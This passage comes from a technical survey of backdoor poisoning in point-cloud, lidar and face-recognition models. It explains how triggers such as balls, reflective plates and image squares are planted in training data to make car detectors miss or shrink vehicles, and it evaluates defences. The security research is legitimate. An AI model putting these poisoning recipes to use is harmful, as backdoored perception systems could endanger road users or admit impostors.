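Visible triggers also did better in *Information Blackhole* (September 2026), which studies backdoors in a different kind of victim model, the autoencoder. The attacker wants the network to reconstruct ordinary objects correctly but turn any object with the trigger into a chosen shape, such as a computer monitor. The attacker controls training and poisons 10% of the data.

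The study measures success by the Chamfer distance between the network's output and the chosen shape, so a lower distance is better for the attacker. The table shows the distances, multiplied by 1,000, for the autoencoder FoldingNet. Each entry gives the result of ordinary poisoning, then the result with an extra training penalty the researchers developed.

| Trigger | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
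|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.5 / 1.3 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 1.6 / 1.4 |
| iBA | 2.2 / 1.9 | 1.4 / 1.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| Smooth warping | 4.4 / 3.4 | 5.9 / 5.1 | 22.1 / 13.8 |

The distance between an ordinary object and its copy was 4.2 to 6.5, so a distance of 1 or 2 indicates a close match to the chosen shape, and 22 indicates a poor one.

Subtle triggers do worse here because the autoencoder is trained mostly to copy objects. A slightly bent chair still has nearly all the features of a chair, so the network tends to produce something like a chair instead of the attacker's target, a monitor. Bending the object more moved the output away from the original shape and towards the target.

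The extra penalty addresses this by making the codes of poisoned objects less likely to form separate clusters for chairs, tables and so on. It reduced the distance in all nine cases, but the ball still gave the best match on every dataset. The ball also did best on a second network, PointDiffusion, where its distance was 0.9 with or without the penalty. On that network, the penalty reduced the distance from 3.5 to 2.9 for iBA and from 10.3 to 8.8 for warping.

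## What happens when poisoned examples keep their correct labels?

Attacks on point clouds become much less reliable. With false labels, the ball trigger in *PointBA* succeeded at least 97% of the time. With correct labels, it succeeded 47% to 83% of the time, even though the attacker also altered the poisoned objects to make the ball easier to learn. The advantage for the attacker is that checking for wrong labels won't reveal the poisoned objects.

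Correct labels make the attack harder because the model can often predict them without using the trigger. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label, and each training step pushes that label's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the target class is "table" and the trigger is a ball. A chair with a ball beside it, falsely labelled "table", might start with p = 0.01. The push is then 0.99, and the ball is the best available explanation for the label. A real table with a ball beside it might have p = 0.99 from its shape alone, so the push is only 0.01 and the model learns almost nothing about the ball.

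In their survey, Guo and colleagues list three ways around this problem: designing an especially strong trigger, making an example's features resemble those of another class, and suppressing the features that normally identify its own class. Researchers have tried a version of each on point clouds.

### Turning tables to make them harder to recognise

Li and colleagues suppress the normal features in PointCBA, the clean-label attack in *PointBA*. The attacker alters only objects from the target class. For each one, they search for a rotation of at most 25° that makes its features as different as possible from those of the other objects in the class:

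$$\max_{\omega}\; \sum_{X_i \neq X_j} \frac{\|\phi(X_j A_\omega) - \phi(X_i)\|}{\|\phi(X_j A_\omega)\|}$$

X_j is the object, A_ω is the rotation, and φ gives the features a clean model computes. The sum covers the other objects in the target class. After rotating the object, the attacker adds the ball and keeps the label. If the rotation lowers p for the table from 0.99 to 0.4, the push in the example above rises from 0.01 to 0.6, and the model can learn to use the ball to help predict the label. At test time the attacker adds only the ball.

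The table shows the success rates in percent, with half of the target class altered, which is at most 5% of the training data.

| Network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.5 | 56.8 | 48.3 |
| PointNet++ | 53.8 | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| DGCNN | 46.8 | 50.9 | 66.6 |
| PointCNN | 63.4 | 61.2 | 51.4 |

Clean accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower than without the attack. To find out how much the rotation helped, Li and colleagues compared three versions on PointNet++:

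| Rotation before adding the ball | ModelNet10 success (%) | ShapeNetPart success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Random | 40.2 | 41.0 |
| Optimised | 53.8 | 48.6 |

Random rotation gave more than half of the improvement on both datasets, without needing a clean model or a search. The ModelNet10 figures again include tables, the target class. If the model classified all the tables correctly, the ball made it misclassify only about 15% of the other objects without rotation and about 49% with optimised rotation.

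### Where PointCBA is weak

The amount of poisoned data only partly explains why the attack's success rate ranged from 23% for bathtubs to 65% for chairs. Desks, dressers and nightstands each make up 5% of ModelNet10, but their success rates were 49%, 44% and 60%. Even altering about 70% of the tables, or 7% of the training data, brought success only to 54%.

The ball also has to be in the right place. When its position varied at random, success fell to as little as 19.9%, while the dirty-label attack remained effective under the same variation. Changes in the ball's size mattered much less. Anyone holding up a real ball would struggle to put it in exactly the same position each time, so PointCBA looks poorly suited to a physical trigger.

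In the main tests, the attacker had a clean model of the same design as the victim's, trained on the full training set. Someone who only contributes data would probably not know the design or have the full training set. Li and colleagues also tested every combination of attacker and victim models across four designs on ModelNet10. Success averaged 62% when the designs matched and 53% when they didn't, so guessing the wrong design reduced success only moderately. They did not test an attacker with less data.

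Routine processing only partly weakened the attack. Outlier removal based on 20 neighbours reduced the success rate from 54% to 41%, and random rotation of up to 30° reduced it to 48%. Li and colleagues suggest that rotation did not reduce it further because, although rotation teaches the model to recognise turned tables, it also makes the ball a more useful clue.

### MorphNet strengthens the trigger instead

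Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds*, trained a network to build a different trigger into every object. MorphNet takes an object and a target class and returns a slightly altered object. It is trained to make a clean PointNet assign the altered object to the target class, while keeping the Chamfer distance from the original small. To poison the training data, the attacker alters some chairs with "chair" as the target, some lamps with "lamp" as the target, and so on, without changing any labels. Once the victim's model has been trained on this data, the attacker can alter a lamp with "chair" as the target, and the model should classify it as a chair.

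The table shows the average attack success rate over all target classes on PointNet, with 30% of the training data altered. The second version of MorphNet adds a penalty for stray points.

| Dataset | Version | Success (%) | After outlier removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | Basic | 82.4 | 5.6 |
| ModelNet40 | Fewer stray points | 62.8 | 17.7 |
| ShapeNetCore, 55 classes | Basic | 76.7 | 4.8 |
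| ShapeNetCore, 55 classes | Fewer stray points | 57.2 | 15.1 |

The basic version did better than PointCBA's 57% on the same network and dataset. It altered far more of the data, but it planted a backdoor for all 40 classes at once and altered a smaller share of each class than PointCBA, which needs half. Clean accuracy barely changed. A version of Turner and colleagues' image attack that used a straight line of 20 points as the trigger succeeded 12% of the time on five target classes, compared with 76% for MorphNet.

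However, part of MorphNet's success may not come from the backdoor. Its altered objects are designed to fool a clean PointNet, so they might fool the victim's PointNet even without poisoning. Success dropped to 42% when the victim used DGCNN and 50% when it used PointNet++. But success increased with the poisoning rate, so the poisoned data contributed something. A fairer measure would subtract the success rate of the same altered objects on a clean model.

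MorphNet also shows a steep trade-off between visibility and success. A stronger penalty on the Chamfer distance reduced that distance by 14% but lowered the success rate from 82% to 57%. SPBA's curvature-based trigger could shrink much further with little loss of success, but its attacker controlled the labels and the training.

Tian and colleagues also claim that MorphNet was the first backdoor attack on point clouds, but *PointBA* appeared online in March 2021 and the MorphNet paper in May. MorphNet was the first clean-label attack on point clouds only if the March version of *PointBA* did not yet include PointCBA.

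Shan and colleagues describe PointCBA-S, a later attack from 2025, as an improvement on PointCBA, but they give no success rates for it. It works only for specific source classes, so a higher success rate would not necessarily mean a better trigger.

### A backdoor that reveals who used the data

A dataset owner can plant a backdoor in the data to find out whether somebody has trained a model on it without permission. *PointNCBW* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a clean-label backdoor designed for this purpose. The paper calls PointCBA the only existing clean-label attack on point clouds, but this overlooks MorphNet.

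PointCBA can alter only objects in the target class, which limits the poison to 2.5% of the data in a dataset with 40 classes of equal size. PointNCBW avoids this limit by altering objects from the other classes. Suppose the target class is "keyboard". The dataset's owner takes a bench, rotates it and shifts its points slightly until a surrogate model computes features similar to a keyboard's. The owner then adds a small ball and keeps the label "bench". A model trained on many such objects learns that the ball means "not a keyboard". To test a suspect model, the owner checks whether it stops recognising keyboards when the ball is added.

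The watermark success rate, unlike an attack success rate, is the share of target-class objects that the model misclassifies in any way when the ball is present. With 1% of the data altered, PointNCBW's watermark succeeded 82% to 98% of the time on two networks and three datasets. PointCBA succeeded 31% to 69% of the time in the same tests, but it had to produce one particular answer, which is harder.

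The owner only needs statistical evidence, so the success rate doesn't have to be high. Wei and colleagues compare the probability the model assigns to "keyboard" with and without the ball, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average drop exceeds a margin τ, usually 0.2. The drop was 0.87 to 0.97 for models trained on the watermarked data and at most 0.02 for models trained on clean data.

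Their paper also derives a condition under which the test is certain to succeed:

$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W + \zeta - \tau - 1) - t_\alpha \sqrt{W - W^2} > 0$$

W is the watermark success rate, m is the number of test objects, ζ is the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct class without the ball, and t_α is the t-test's critical value. If ζ is 0.9 and the ball works on only half of the objects, about 20 test objects are enough at the 5% significance level. Without a margin (τ = 0), the test would have wrongly flagged a model trained on clean data, because the ball slightly lowers any model's confidence.

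Wei and colleagues acknowledge that someone else could exploit the backdoor, but consider the threat minor because the model fails to recognise only one class. How serious the threat is depends on the class, because if it were "pedestrian", a car might fail to recognise anyone carrying a ball.

### Few results for faces

There are few clean-label results for face recognition. The main ones come from Dao and colleagues' tests of real accessories, where attack success rates ranged from 0% to 98%, and from the simulated reflections and faint waves in *MakeupAttack*.

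*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks* (2024), another version of Dao and colleagues' study, reports that its attack differs from digital ones because the poisoned photographs contain small changes that imitate the features of people wearing the trigger, so the model does not simply memorise a fixed pattern. This may be why unintended objects also activate the backdoor, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

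Clean-label attacks on face recognition are also harder in practice because the attacker has to alter correctly labeled photographs of the person they want to impersonate, which the dirty-label sunglasses attack did not require.

Studies of general images suggest that the choice of trigger matters greatly. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tested clean-label versions of WaNet and ISSBA on 100 classes of photographs and found that they had little effect, even with 80% of the target class altered. By contrast, *Narcissus* (2022) reports a highly effective attack that alters only 0.05% of the training set, by an attacker who knows only examples of the target class. Correct labels therefore don't rule out a reliable backdoor with very little poison, although the point-cloud methods have not achieved one.

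### Checking labels and looking at shapes

Correct labels help hide poisoned objects from anyone who checks objects against their labels. Li and colleagues simulated this check by training a simple classifier on standard shape measurements from a trusted fifth of ModelNet10, then removing objects whose labels seemed wrong. The filter caught up to 82% of the dirty-label poison but only 14% of the correctly labeled poison from PointCBA. It also discarded clean objects that made up as much as 24% of the dataset, so against PointCBA it may have done no better than deleting objects at random.

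Someone who looks at the shapes is much more likely to notice the poisoning than someone who only checks the labels. PointCBA uses the same kind of ball that viewers found highly suspicious, and a table turned by 25° may stand out in a dataset where all the other tables face the same way. A single added point should be much harder to spot than a ball, and attacks using one still succeeded 44% to 58% of the time on PointNet++.

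MorphNet adds no separate object, but it sometimes leaves stray points or visible distortions, such as a bent lamp stand. Its success rate fell almost to zero after outlier removal, which suggests that the trigger consists largely of stray points that a viewer might also notice. The papers on PointCBA, MorphNet and PointNCBW support their claims of stealth with example pictures and distances, not with viewer tests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a very detailed inspection could reveal their watermark, but argue that this would take too much work on a large dataset.

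## Do point-cloud triggers work on scans from real sensors?

Some point-cloud triggers work on scans from real sensors, but they have been physically tested only on detectors, which find objects in a whole street scene. Two teams put real objects in front of a real scanner, and in their main tests a backdoored detector missed a car or misjudged its size at least 89% of the time. The tests on classifiers all used triggers added by software.

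### How a scan differs from a sampled model

A lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, sends out pulses of light in closely spaced directions and times their return. It records only the side of an object facing it, and the number of points depends on the object's distance, whereas points sampled from a computer model cover the whole object and are fixed in number.

Suppose a lidar's pulses are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. At 10 metres, they land about 3.5 cm and 7 cm apart, so a plate 30 cm wide and 20 cm high returns about 25 points. At 40 metres, the gaps are four times as wide, and the plate returns one or two points.

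The viewing angle changes as the scanner moves past an object, and other objects may block the view. Li and colleagues note that scanned objects are often partly hidden, distorted or noisy. They argue that this helps an attacker, who can disguise a trigger as noise in data that people find hard to inspect. But gaps and noise can also destroy a trigger.

The reflected intensity at each point depends partly on the material. A mirror-like surface sends most of the light away unless it faces the scanner, while a matt surface scatters some of it back from most angles. Ning and colleagues used intensity as a trigger, but only by editing files.

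To act as a trigger, a real object has to return enough points at the relevant distance, from whichever side the scanner approaches. It also has to stay in roughly the right place and look much like the version in the training data.

### What counts as success for a detector

Unlike a classifier, a detector receives the whole scene, often around 100,000 points, and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, size, direction, class and confidence. An attack can make it leave out a box, shrink one or give one the wrong class.

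Even without a backdoor, a detector might miss a car with a bulky item on it. None of the studies below reports testing its trigger on a clean detector, so it is unclear how much of the attacks' success is due to the poisoning.

### Large objects on a real car

In the first physical test, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used everyday objects on a car's roof to hide the car from a detector called PIXOR (*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2022). Their attacker contributes training data and knows the design of the victim's model. The attacker adds a simulated scan of the object to cars in KITTI scenes and deletes those cars' boxes from the labels, with a poisoning rate of 14%.

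A car without a box looks suspicious to anyone checking the data, so the team also tried a version with decoys, which are clusters of points that the detector processes much like vehicles but that don't look like vehicles to people. The decoys carry the trigger and have no boxes, and every real car keeps its box.

For the physical test, the team drove a car with a lidar towards a target car, closing the distance from 30 metres to 5. The table shows how often the detector missed the target.

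| Object on the target car | Scans | Missed, boxes deleted (%) | Missed, decoys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bag, as in training | 187 | 96 | 94 |
| Ball, as in training | 130 | 97 | 89 |
| Large bag, moved by 10 cm | 427 | 92 | 89 |
| Large bag, target car moving | 256 | 95 | 93 |
| Ball, another car passing | 177 | 92 | 90 |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76 | 65 |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76 | 68 |

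Without the trigger, the backdoored detector found at most 10 percentage points fewer cars than a clean one. In digital tests, the attack's success rate rose from just over 50% with 2% of the data poisoned to 92% with 14% poisoned, so the poisoning contributed.

The evidence is narrower than the number of scans suggests, because they all come from repeated approaches to one car with one sensor. Neighbouring scans are therefore nearly identical, and none was taken from more than 30 metres away. The results for the suitcase and the box also suggest that ordinary luggage could set off the backdoor by accident.

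Zhang and colleagues asked 50 people to mark all the vehicles in a set of scans containing the decoys. The participants marked the decoys as vehicles in only 13.5% of responses. This shows that the decoys don't look like cars, but people looking for signs of tampering might still have found them odd.

### A small plate with a strong reflection

Later researchers objected mainly to the size of these triggers, a bag over a metre long and a ball 80 cm across. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls them easy to detect and impractical. Much the same team then looked for a smaller object that a lidar would still pick up reliably. In *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), they used a flat plate about 20 by 30 cm, disguised as an ordinary car sticker, with a coating that scatters laser light strongly.

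Their attacker can alter part of a public dataset, including its labels, and knows the wavelength of the victim's lidar, but not the design of the model. Since the training data contains only a simulated plate, the simulation has to resemble a real scan. The amount of light a rough surface returns depends on the angle of the beam, which the attacker can't know in advance. The researchers therefore averaged a standard reflection model over all angles, which gives

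$$R \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A + \frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

R is the simulated intensity, ρ is the fraction of light that the surface scatters, and A and B depend on its roughness. The number of points on the simulated plate also falls with distance:

$$n = \max\!\left(m, \frac{s\,w}{d}\right) \times \max\!\left(m, \frac{s\,h}{d}\right)$$

Here w and h are the plate's width and height, d is the distance, and s depends on how closely the scanner's pulses are spaced. The minimum m stops the simulated plate from disappearing at long range, although a real plate might vanish.

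The team poisoned 15% of the KITTI training data to teach the detectors to shrink the box around any car with the plate. They then collected about 500 real lidar and camera captures with the real plate on a car. For comparison, they retrained the detectors using two earlier attacks, Zhang and colleagues' and BadLiDet (2023). The table gives success rates on the real captures, in percent.

| Detector | *MOBA* | Zhang and colleagues' method | BadLiDet |
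|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 93.9 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| SECOND | 94.0 | 34.3 | 40.2 |
| PointPillars | 90.2 | 39.5 | 46.2 |

Chaturvedi and colleagues used the same small plate as the trigger for all three methods, so the earlier methods' low figures don't show that a large bag or ball would fail. The figures do suggest that a small trigger needs a more careful simulation.

The main rates also seem to be based on few scans, because many of them match a whole number of scans out of 49, such as 46 out of 49 for VoxelNet. The rates for the three viewing directions (91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42%) match 11 out of 12, 8 out of 9 and 27 out of 28, which total 46 out of 49.

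Small differences mean little with so few scans. On MVX-Net, a detector that combines lidar and camera data, the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time with the modelled intensity and 91.8% with random intensities, a gap of perhaps two scans. With no intensity, it succeeded 81.6% of the time.

Material mattered more. Attacks using plates of other materials succeeded 37% to 78% of the time. The team's scoring formula for materials correctly ranked the coating first, but it ranked paper last even though paper did better than one of the bare metals in the real test.

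The attack succeeded 100% of the time at close and long range and 80% of the time at medium range. The dip may be due to chance, since losing points with distance would lower success most at long range. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. With only 5% of the data poisoned, success fell to 70% on VoxelNet and 65% on MVX-Net.

### A clean-label attack that exists only in files

*Mirage*, from June 2026, assumes a weaker attacker, who only leaves an object where data-collection cars will drive past, and the labels stay correct. *Mirage* credits Zhang and colleagues with a backdoor that carries over to the physical world, but argues that their use of altered labels is unrealistic because companies review labels. It also classes Zhang and colleagues' attack as black-box, although their attacker knows the victim's design.

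*Mirage* describes an attack meant to make a detector report pedestrians and cyclists as cars. The attacker designs a cluster of points that a surrogate detector recognizes as a car, then adds it to real cars in the training data. Poisoning 16 of 3,260 KITTI scenes (0.5%) was enough for the attack to work on PointPillars. The researchers tested the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, and compared it with a random cluster of the same size that they also used to poison a detector. Tests on the SECOND detector used 10% poisoning and a slightly larger cluster.

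| Detector | Cluster | Reported as a car (%) | Vanished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Random | 42 | 58 |
| PointPillars | Optimised | 73 | 26 |
| SECOND | Random | 56.5 | 27.5 |
| SECOND | Optimised | 47.5 | 27 |

On PointPillars, the random cluster disrupted every detection, so optimising the points only made the detector more likely to report a car. On SECOND, optimising the points helped only with confident errors. With a minimum confidence of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the optimised cluster succeeded 25.5% of the time and the random one 8%.

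The scoring was generous because a "car" anywhere within 3 metres of the cluster counted as a success for PointPillars, and within 5 metres for SECOND. The attacker also used 600 KITTI scenes to design the trigger, including the ones they later poisoned. That is more access to data than someone who only leaves an object by the road would have.

All of these tests inserted the trigger digitally, and the inserted cluster would be hard to reproduce with a physical object. It started as a ball of points two metres across and had 1,000 points at any distance. With the pulse spacing in the earlier example, even a solid ball that size would return only about 320 points at 20 metres. The paper argues that existing materials could produce a suitable trigger, but the device it illustrates is only about 40 cm across and is meant to make the detector miss cyclists. Clusters less than about two metres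 across rarely made the detector report a car. The researchers leave a physical test to future work.

### A trigger that only the camera sees

Many self-driving systems combine lidar with cameras. Chaturvedi and colleagues showed in *BadFusion* that a trigger in the camera image alone can be enough to backdoor such a system. Their attacker alters training images and labels but not the lidar data, and knows nothing about the model.

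Combining lidar with a camera weakens ordinary image triggers. These systems typically match each lidar point to a spot in the image and ignore the rest of the image. Usually only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels in a 15-by-15 square coincide with a lidar point, and they aren't the same pixels each time. A detailed pattern is therefore lost, and three older image triggers succeeded at most 8% of the time on a system called Focals Conv-F.

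*BadFusion* avoids this problem by using a single-colour square, which looks the same whichever pixels remain, and placing it where the lidar is likely to return many points. With 15% of the KITTI training data poisoned, the trigger made MVX-Net shrink a car's bounding box 95% of the time, Focals Conv-F 91% and EPNet 92%. On EPNet, which also uses neighbouring pixels, two of the older triggers already worked at least 92% of the time.

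These tests were digital and covered only cars that were easy to detect. *MOBA* later tested the method on its real captures, and it succeeded 63% of the time. But the training used a trigger in both the lidar data and the images, so this result does not show how well a real sticker would work through the camera alone.

### No physical test of a classifier

*Information Blackhole* reports that research on point-cloud backdoors has dealt mainly with classifiers. None of the classifier studies described so far scanned a real trigger. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that four earlier papers on classifiers had tested their attacks only digitally, including one with "physically realizable" in its title.

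Xiang and colleagues came closest to testing this by adding a simulated ball to real KITTI scans of people and vehicles. Their result shows that a classifier can learn a backdoor from sparse, one-sided clouds, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would respond to a real ball.

The detector results make this plausible. PointPillars, for example, summarises small groups of points with max pooling, much as PointNet does for a whole object, so both might respond similarly to a compact cluster. But the physical attacks on detectors only had to hide a car or shrink its bounding box, whereas an attack on a classifier usually has to produce one particular wrong answer. Of the detector attacks above, only *Mirage* attempts this.

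A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could scan people with and without a real ball at several distances, cut them out of the scenes, and run both a backdoored classifier and a clean one on the resulting point clouds.

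## Do defences find these triggers?

Four well-known defences mostly failed to find backdoors triggered by objects worn on the face. Newer methods for face recognition did better in their designers' tests, but some raised many false alarms and others were tested on only a few kinds of trigger. For point clouds, two defences usually work against a small cluster of added points, but their designers tested them only on that trigger.

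### Data, model or input

A defender can inspect the training data, the finished model or each input as it arrives. A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on.

Activation Clustering looks for poisoned examples in the training data. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and, for each label, such as "person A", records how strongly the neurons in a late layer respond to each photograph with that label. A clustering algorithm then splits the photographs into two groups according to these responses. In the sunglasses example, A's real photographs should form one group, because the model recognises the face, and the poisoned photographs should form the other, because the model responds to the glasses. The defender decides which group is poisoned, often choosing the smaller one, then removes it and retrains the model. The method assumes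 that clean and poisoned examples with the same label activate different neurons.

Spectral Signatures relies on a similar assumption. For each label, it finds the direction in which the responses vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it.

Neural Cleanse inspects the finished model and needs only some clean photographs. For each label t, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to any photograph. Raj and colleagues write a search of this kind as

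$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+v),\, t\big) + \lambda_1\, TV(v) + \lambda_2 \|v\|_1 \Big]$$

where v is the change added to every clean photograph x. The first term is small when the model answers t, TV(v) grows with the number of edges in the change, and ‖v‖₁ is the change's total size. Setting λ₁ to zero gives a search equivalent to Neural Cleanse's.

Neural Cleanse then checks whether one label needs an unusually small change. Suppose the median change for the ten employees covers 1,000 pixels, and a typical label differs from that by 110. If a sticker backdoor lets the search reach "person A" by changing only 400 pixels, A's score is 600/110, or 5.5. Neural Cleanse treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. A trigger that needs 850 pixels would score only 1.4 and go undetected. The method therefore depends on the trigger being much smaller than the change needed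 to reach a label without one.

STRIP inspects each input. It blends the photograph with several clean ones and measures how uncertain the model's answers are, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the probability the model gives to person i. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 3.3 if it considers all ten employees equally likely. Blends of an ordinary photograph should confuse the model. If the photograph contains a strong trigger, the model should keep answering "person A" whatever else is in the blend, and STRIP rejects photographs with such low entropy. The assumption here is that the trigger still works after blending.

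### How the four did on worn objects

Wenger and colleagues tested all four defences on their backdoored face models, using every trigger except the earrings and poisoning 25% of the training data. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged and the percentage of poisoned photographs that each of the other three defences caught.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
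|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |

The results cover ten target people, so the 10% figure for Neural Cleanse probably means one model out of ten. When Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to reject 5% of clean photographs, it caught only 11% of photographs with the outline tattoo.

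Activation Clustering did worse than the table suggests, because it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs. A defender who discarded 58% of the photographs at random would have caught more of the poison. The high poisoning rate may partly explain this failure. Poisoned photographs outnumbered clean ones under the target's name, so a defender who removed the smaller group would tend to remove the clean ones. Testing a digital trigger at the same rate would show how much of the failure comes from using real objects as triggers.

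Spectral Signatures detected over 40% of the poisoned photographs, but removing them and retraining the model lowered attack success by less than 2%. This is unsurprising because about 80 poisoned photographs would remain, roughly 16% of the data, which is still within the 15% to 25% that these triggers need.

### Why a bandana is hard to find

These defences can miss a bandana that a person would notice at once, because none of them looks for objects. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change with a large effect, and a bandana is a large change. STRIP blends the input with another photograph. This works well for bright, distinctive pixel patterns, which remain visible in the blend, but Wenger and colleagues found that real objects fade into the other photograph.

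Activation Clustering fails because clean photographs and photographs with a worn trigger activate many of the same neurons, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86. Wenger and colleagues believe this happens because a network trained on real photographs may already have features that respond to everyday objects. An artificial pixel pattern is more likely to produce a distinct response.

Trigger size can't fully explain Neural Cleanse's failures, because the defence missed every model that had one of the small tattoos as its trigger. The attacker in these tests also made no attempt to avoid detection. Wenger and colleagues chose the trigger objects for their variety, before applying any defence.

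### Searching a wardrobe

Raj and colleagues extended the Neural Cleanse approach to find real accessories used as triggers. They first ran the search in the formula above on 200 clean photographs, with the edge penalty switched on. Nobody could wear the resulting pattern, so they took pictures of real accessories, found the position and size at which each best matched the pattern, and pasted each one onto clean photographs that way. Their best guess at the trigger was the accessory that most often made the model label the photographs as the target.

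To test this, they trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different digital trigger: sunglasses, a hat, a mask, a bow-tie or a fake moustache in a particular colour. The defender's collection held 50 similar accessories but no exact copies. The method's top five guesses included an accessory of the right kind and colour 74% of the time, compared with 66% without the edge penalty and 56% for a simple search that pasted every accessory at many positions and sizes. When 101 unrelated objects were added to the collection, the method's rate fell to 68% and the simple search's to 38%.

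These figures apply only when the defender already knows who the target is. To find out whether a network has a backdoor, the defender has to repeat the search for every person and flag the network if any accessory succeeds more than 80% of the time. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, Raj and colleagues report catching 94% of the backdoored ones, but they also flagged half of the clean ones. They interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors, meaning accessories that happen to fool an untampered network. A security team might want to know about those, but a flag is poor evidence of an attack when half of the clean networks are flagged too.

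The method also depends on what is in the collection, because a set of hats and glasses might not contain anything similar to a tattoo used as the trigger. Backdoors that required two accessories at once were harder to identify, with a top-five rate of 20%, although the accessories the search suggested still activated the backdoor 89% of the time on average.

### Asking AI models what looks odd

*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called TrueBiometric. It gives each picture to five AI models that can describe images, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and prompts them to look for anything that seems artificial or out of place. If at least three report something suspicious, TrueBiometric flags the picture.

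The test used 100 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and two face collections, PubFig and LFW. Between 10 and 17 pictures in each set contained a trigger, either a hidden patch or a make-up overlay. A vote among five models caught all of them and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean pictures from PubFig, 1.2% from LFW and 2.2% from CIFAR-10. These results are good, but the samples were small, and a method that misses a quarter of such pictures in the long run could still catch ten out of ten. Voting may not have been necessary, because one of the models, GPT-4.1, made no mistakes on either face collection.

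Real sunglasses would be a harder test because the models are instructed to look for glasses or hats that appear digitally inserted, and a real pair would not look inserted. If the models flagged all glasses instead, the system would reject everyone who wears them.

Wahida and colleagues also claim to "correct" 100% of the poisoned pictures. They adjust the pixels of a flagged picture until a classifier gives the correct label, which they supply. This doesn't show that the trigger has gone, because someone with access to a classifier can often steer a picture to almost any label this way. The classifier had also been trained only on clean data, so it had no backdoor. The method needs the correct name, which isn't known in advance when a face recognition system is in use. The changes were large, and on LFW the largest change to any pixel in a picture averaged a third of the full brightness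 range.

### Checking networks that produce embeddings

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger label by label, but an open-set system has no fixed list of labels. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (Unnervik and Marcel, 2022) examines the network's weights instead. The defender trains several clean networks of the same design on trusted data and fits a statistical model to the weights in one late layer. The defender treats a suspect network as backdoored if its weights in that layer are very unlikely under the model.

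Unnervik and Marcel fitted their model to 18 clean FaceNet networks, then tested it on 12 other clean ones and 22 with backdoors. The backdoors used digital triggers such as a checkerboard, a flower and an eyebrow, in varying positions. Some threshold on the scores would have separated the two groups without error, but a defender would have to choose it without seeing the backdoored networks.

The set-up made detection easier than it might be in practice. All the networks started from the same published weights, and training changed only the last layers, so the defender knew where to look. The training loss also gave extra weight to the impostor and the victim, which may itself have made the backdoored networks unusual. Unnervik found that further training on data that included poison mostly changed the layers near the output in two other networks, which offers some support for concentrating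 on late layers. But an attacker who poisons the data from the start might leave a different pattern. The defender also needs a clean copy of the training data and enough computing power to train many networks.

A later method avoids these requirements by running two networks side by side. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, train a simple translator that converts one network's embeddings into the other's format, using unlabelled photographs. For each new photograph, they compute

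$$s = \cos\big(W e_1 + c,\; e_2\big)$$

where e₁ and e₂ are the two networks' embeddings, and W and c are the translator's learned numbers. If Ben wears a trigger that makes the first network produce Anna's embedding, the second network should still produce Ben's. The similarity s is then low, and the system rejects the photograph.

They tested the method on FaceNet networks with a backdoor triggered by either a large checkerboard or a small white square. Each was paired with another FaceNet or with a different network, InsightFace. The results depend heavily on how many clean photographs the system is allowed to reject. The averages and ranges below cover ten combinations of trigger and networks.

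| Clean photographs rejected (%) | Photographs with the trigger missed: average (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 14–91 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.6–49 |
| 5 | 4 | 0–13 |

At the strictest setting, the system misses few attacks but turns away one genuine user in 20. Pairs of clean networks also rejected 13% to 31% of photographs with a patch at that setting, so some of the disagreement comes from the patch itself. An unusual but innocent accessory might also cause rejections.

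An attacker would need the same backdoor in both networks to defeat the method. Unnervik and colleagues consider this difficult because the networks can come from different suppliers. But if both suppliers trained on the same public dataset, a single contributor to that dataset could poison both networks. The experiments included pairs with two different backdoors, but no pairs with the same backdoor.

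### Finding a cluster of added points

Gao and colleagues note that outlier removal and rotation augmentation can weaken some point-cloud triggers, but these defences don't reveal whether a model has a backdoor. Xiang, Miller and colleagues, who also devised the density-matched cluster, designed a detector that does in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021). They assume that the defender has the finished model and ten clean objects per class, but no training data.

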